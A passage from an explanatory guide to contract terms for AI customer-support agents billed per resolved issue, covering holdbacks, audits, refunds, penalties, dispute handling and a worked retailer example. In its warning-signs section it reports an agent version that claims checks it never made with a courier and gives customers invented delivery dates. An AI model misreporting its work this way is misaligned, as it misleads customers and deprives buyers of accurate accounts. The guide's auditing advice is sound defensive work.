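With a holdback, the buyer keeps part of each payment until it has finished checking the work. This is easier than collecting a refund from a vendor that refuses to pay or has run out of money. A holdback also helps under terms like Google's, which forbid either side from offsetting one payment against another, so the buyer cannot deduct an audit refund from its next payment.

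The vendor has to wait for money it has mostly earned, and a small vendor may charge more to make up for this. If a vendor borrows at 10% a year, waiting 60 days for $4,950 costs it about $81. The contract should set a date for releasing the money, so that the buyer cannot delay payment by delaying the audit.

The contract also needs a clawback clause that lets the buyer apply the audit sample's error rate to the whole bill. The vendor can fairly object that it is refunding an estimate, so the two sides should agree in advance who draws the sample, who reviews it and how to treat missing evidence. The buyer should also insist on refunds in cash or as a deduction from the bill, rather than as credits. Google's credits were most useful to advertisers that wanted to keep buying ads from Google, and under the Australian terms an advertiser must use them within 60 days.

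Refunds should start with the first false claim, and any tolerance should apply only to penalties. Google's Australian terms instead include a 10% tolerance in disputes where Google counts more display impressions than the advertiser's own ad server. If Google counts 1,000,000 and the server counts 800,000, the advertiser can get credit for only 100,000.

The penalty has to apply to honest errors too, but it need not be large when the refund already covers the whole bill. Courts in the United States and England can also refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the harm. If each failed case costs the buyer $6 in staff time, the buyer can justify a penalty of $0.99 per false claim far more easily than one of $99.

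### Suppliers, disputes and changes

A vendor may blame a false claim on a company that supplies part of its agent. Intercom's *Terms & Policies* explains that its AI products use language models from other companies, its own technology, or both. The buyer has no contract with those suppliers, so the vendor should refund a false claim whoever caused it. This can be hard on a vendor whose agent malfunctions because a supplier changed its model overnight. The contract could waive the penalty, but not the refund, if the vendor reports such a fault promptly.

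Buyers should also look for a general limit on liability and exclude refunds for false claims from it. Google's Australian terms, for example, cap most liability at the last three months' charges or A$25,000, whichever is greater.

If the two sides disagree about a claim, someone neutral should decide. When Yahoo settled a separate click fraud case, it agreed to investigate claims in a process overseen by a retired federal judge, according to JURIST's *Yahoo! ‘click fraud’ settlement wins preliminary approval from federal judge* (2006). Intercom's terms require arbitration, and Google's US terms have allowed "batch arbitration" of nearly identical claims since July 2026. Formal arbitration costs far too much for a dispute over a few support conversations. The buyer and vendor can instead name an expert who reads the evidence and decides within days for a fixed fee, which the loser pays. The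 expert will not know the buyer's business as well as the buyer's staff do, so the buyer has to write down its support policies.

The contract should also cover changes to the agent and to the definition of the billable event. Intercom, for instance, widened its definition when it began to charge for some handoffs. Under its terms, changes normally apply from the next renewal, but Intercom can introduce product or price changes earlier. A customer that objects can leave and recover its prepaid fees for the remaining period, but it can't insist on the old terms. Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* also lets a customer leave if the service misses its availability target for two months in a row. These rights are of little use to a buyer that has already reduced its support staff.

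A buyer should therefore ask for a definition that stays fixed until renewal, but should let the vendor change the agent before then to fix faults quickly. Same-day notice of a new version is enough if each claim lists the version that did the work, because the buyer can then compare error rates before and after the change.

### When the vendor can count the money as revenue

Refund terms also affect a vendor's accounts. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* explains that under US rules, a vendor that charges a fixed price per successful outcome can often record revenue as the outcomes occur. To qualify, the vendor needs a contract that defines success clearly enough for both sides to tell when it has happened. The definition can require, for example, that nobody reverses or challenges the outcome within a set period.

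Accounting becomes harder when the price depends on results over many months. In one of Deloitte's examples, a vendor earns $18,000 in any month its agent resolves at least 80% of eligible refund requests, less between 60% and 80%, and nothing below 60%. If the success rate resets each month, the vendor records each month's fee once it knows the result. If the fee depends on the success rate for the whole year, the vendor has to estimate the total fee at the start, spread it over the year and keep revising the estimate.

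A vendor will therefore probably prefer monthly audits that each affect only that month's bill to one large correction at the end of the year. It also cannot count as revenue money it expects to refund. If earlier audits suggest that 3% of its claims are false, it should set aside about 3% of each bill until that bill's audit is complete.

### A contract for 50,000 claims a month

Suppose a retailer buys an AI support agent from a vendor. The example relies on these assumptions:

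- Each month, 75,000 customers contact the retailer with one issue each. The vendor bills for 50,000 of these at $0.99, for a total of $49,500.
- Without the agent, 40% of contacts would end without staff. Each contact that staff handle costs $6.
- Each review takes five minutes and costs $3. Reviewers recognise 90% of false claims.
- The retailer's staff spend ten hours a month on the automatic screen, at $36 an hour.
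- The vendor spends one cent on each false claim.

The two sides agree on the following terms.

| Term | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Billable event | The agent answers the customer's request correctly or completes the requested action. Staff do no work on the issue, and the customer does not raise it again within 14 days. |
| Silent customers | The vendor can bill if the answer was correct and complete. |
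| Records | Each claim includes the issue and order numbers, the agent's actions and its version. The vendor supplies full logs for audited claims within five days and keeps all logs for 12 months, even if the contract ends. |
| Automatic screen | The retailer rejects duplicates, issues that customers raised again, and refunds that its payment provider has no record of. |
| Audit | An outside firm reviews 400 random claims from those that pass the screen, plus 40 test claims with known answers. |
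| Refund | The share of false claims in the sample, multiplied by the month's bill. |
| Penalty | $0.99 for each estimated false claim above 3% of the total. |
| Holdback | The retailer keeps 10% of the bill until 60 days after the month ends. |
| Challenges | The retailer has 120 days from the invoice date, or longer if the vendor fabricated claims. |
| Disputes | A named expert decides within ten days. The loser pays $50 per claim. |
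| Changes | The definition stays fixed until renewal. The vendor gives same-day notice of a new agent version. |
| Holdout | Each quarter, 2,000 randomly chosen customers go to staff instead of the agent. |

The audit of 400 claims costs $1,200, or about 2.4% of the bill. The test claims add $120 and the screen $360. The holdout costs about $1,880 a quarter, or $627 a month, after subtracting the vendor fees the retailer avoids. In total, the retailer spends about $2,307 a month on checking, or 4.7% of the bill.

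### One month under the contract

For March, the vendor submits 51,000 claims on April 15, after the 14-day limit has passed for every issue. The screen rejects 1,000 of them because customers had raised 600 of the issues again, 250 claims were duplicates, and 150 reported refunds that the payment provider had no record of. The retailer owes $49,500 for the other 50,000. It pays $44,550 and holds back $4,950.

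The reviewers then find 26 false claims in the random sample of 400. The vendor disputes five of these findings, and the expert overturns two, which leaves 24 false claims, or 6%. The refund is

0.06 × $49,500 = $2,970

The margin of error on the 6% is

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94/400) = 2.3 percentage points

This makes the margin of error on the refund about $1,150, so a perfect count by the same reviewers would probably give a refund between $1,820 and $4,120. The vendor accepts the middle figure because errors in the monthly estimates tend to cancel out.

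The penalty applies to the 3% of claims above the tolerance and comes to $1,485. The retailer deducts a total of $4,455 from the holdback and pays the vendor the remaining $495. At this error rate, each finding in the sample is worth $247.50 to the vendor, so it makes sense to pay an expert $50 to settle a dispute over a 99-cent claim.

These terms discourage false claims above the tolerance. If reviewers recognise 90% of false claims, each extra one brings the vendor 98 cents after its one-cent cost, but costs the vendor about $1.78 on average. Below the tolerance there is no penalty, and the vendor gains about 9 cents per false claim. At 1,500 false claims a month, this comes to roughly $130, which the retailer can accept as the price of not penalising ordinary mistakes.

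The retailer should still keep the agent and get the fault repaired. From the latest holdout, it estimates that 41% of contacts would end without staff if there were no agent, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The agent therefore prevents about 19,250 staff contacts a month, which would have cost $115,500. Even after subtracting 3,000 contacts for the estimated false claims, the saving is $97,500, almost twice the agent's bill.

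### Warning signs

The retailer could have suspected a problem before the audit finished.

| Measure | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billed claims in which the customer fell silent | 58% | 61% | 69% |
| Submitted claims whose issue the customer raised again | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Agent reports that share a sentence with at least 50 others | 4% | 5% | 14% |
| False claims in the audit sample | 2.0% | 2.5% | 6.0% |

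Each of the first three measures can rise for innocent reasons. More customers may stop replying because the agent's answers have improved. More may come back because of a delivery strike, and a new template can make honest reports look alike. When all three measures rise in the same month, the retailer should look more closely.

In this case, the version numbers narrow the search. The vendor introduced a new version of its agent in mid-March. Of the 200 claims sampled from each version, 6 were false for the old version and 18 for the new one. In 11 of those 18, the agent used the same sentence to claim that it had checked the delivery with the courier. The retailer's log showed no such check.

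The retailer can now add a rule to its screen that checks this sentence against its log. It should also apply the rule to all of March's claims, to find customers who were given an invented delivery date and send them the correct one. It cannot get a second refund for those claims, because the refund based on the sample already covers them.

The audit doesn't always pay for itself. The audit and test claims together cost $1,320 a month, but February's error rate of 2.5% led to a refund of only about $1,238. If the rate stays below 3% for several months after the repair, the retailer could switch to a quarterly audit and keep the monthly screen.

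### When checking costs more than it saves

Suppose a small shop buys the same agent and is billed $990 a month for 1,000 claims. The retailer's full set of checks would cost the shop more than twice as much as the agent. At an error rate of 6%, the shop loses about $59 a month to false claims. Auditing a sample of 400 claims would cost $1,200, which the shop could recover only if the sample were drawn from more than 20,000 claims, or over 20 months' worth. A sample of 50 would cost $150, still far more than the monthly loss, and its margin of error would be more than six percentage points.

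The shop can do better by choosing a vendor that lists every billed conversation, setting a hard monthly spending limit (Intercom offers one), and avoiding a long commitment so that it can leave easily. It could also give up its right to audit in exchange for a lower price. A 5% discount would save it $49.50 a month, most of what it loses to false claims at a 6% error rate.

Once a month, someone at the shop can spend half an hour comparing the billed order numbers with its refunds and with customers who came back, then read ten randomly chosen conversations. This takes 80 minutes in total, which costs $48 at $36 an hour. Ten conversations are too few to calculate a refund, but if a fifth of claims are false, there is an 89% chance that the ten will include at least one false claim. If three or more of the ten are false, the error rate is almost certainly above 6%, and the shop should stop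 using the agent for that kind of request until the vendor has explained the failures.
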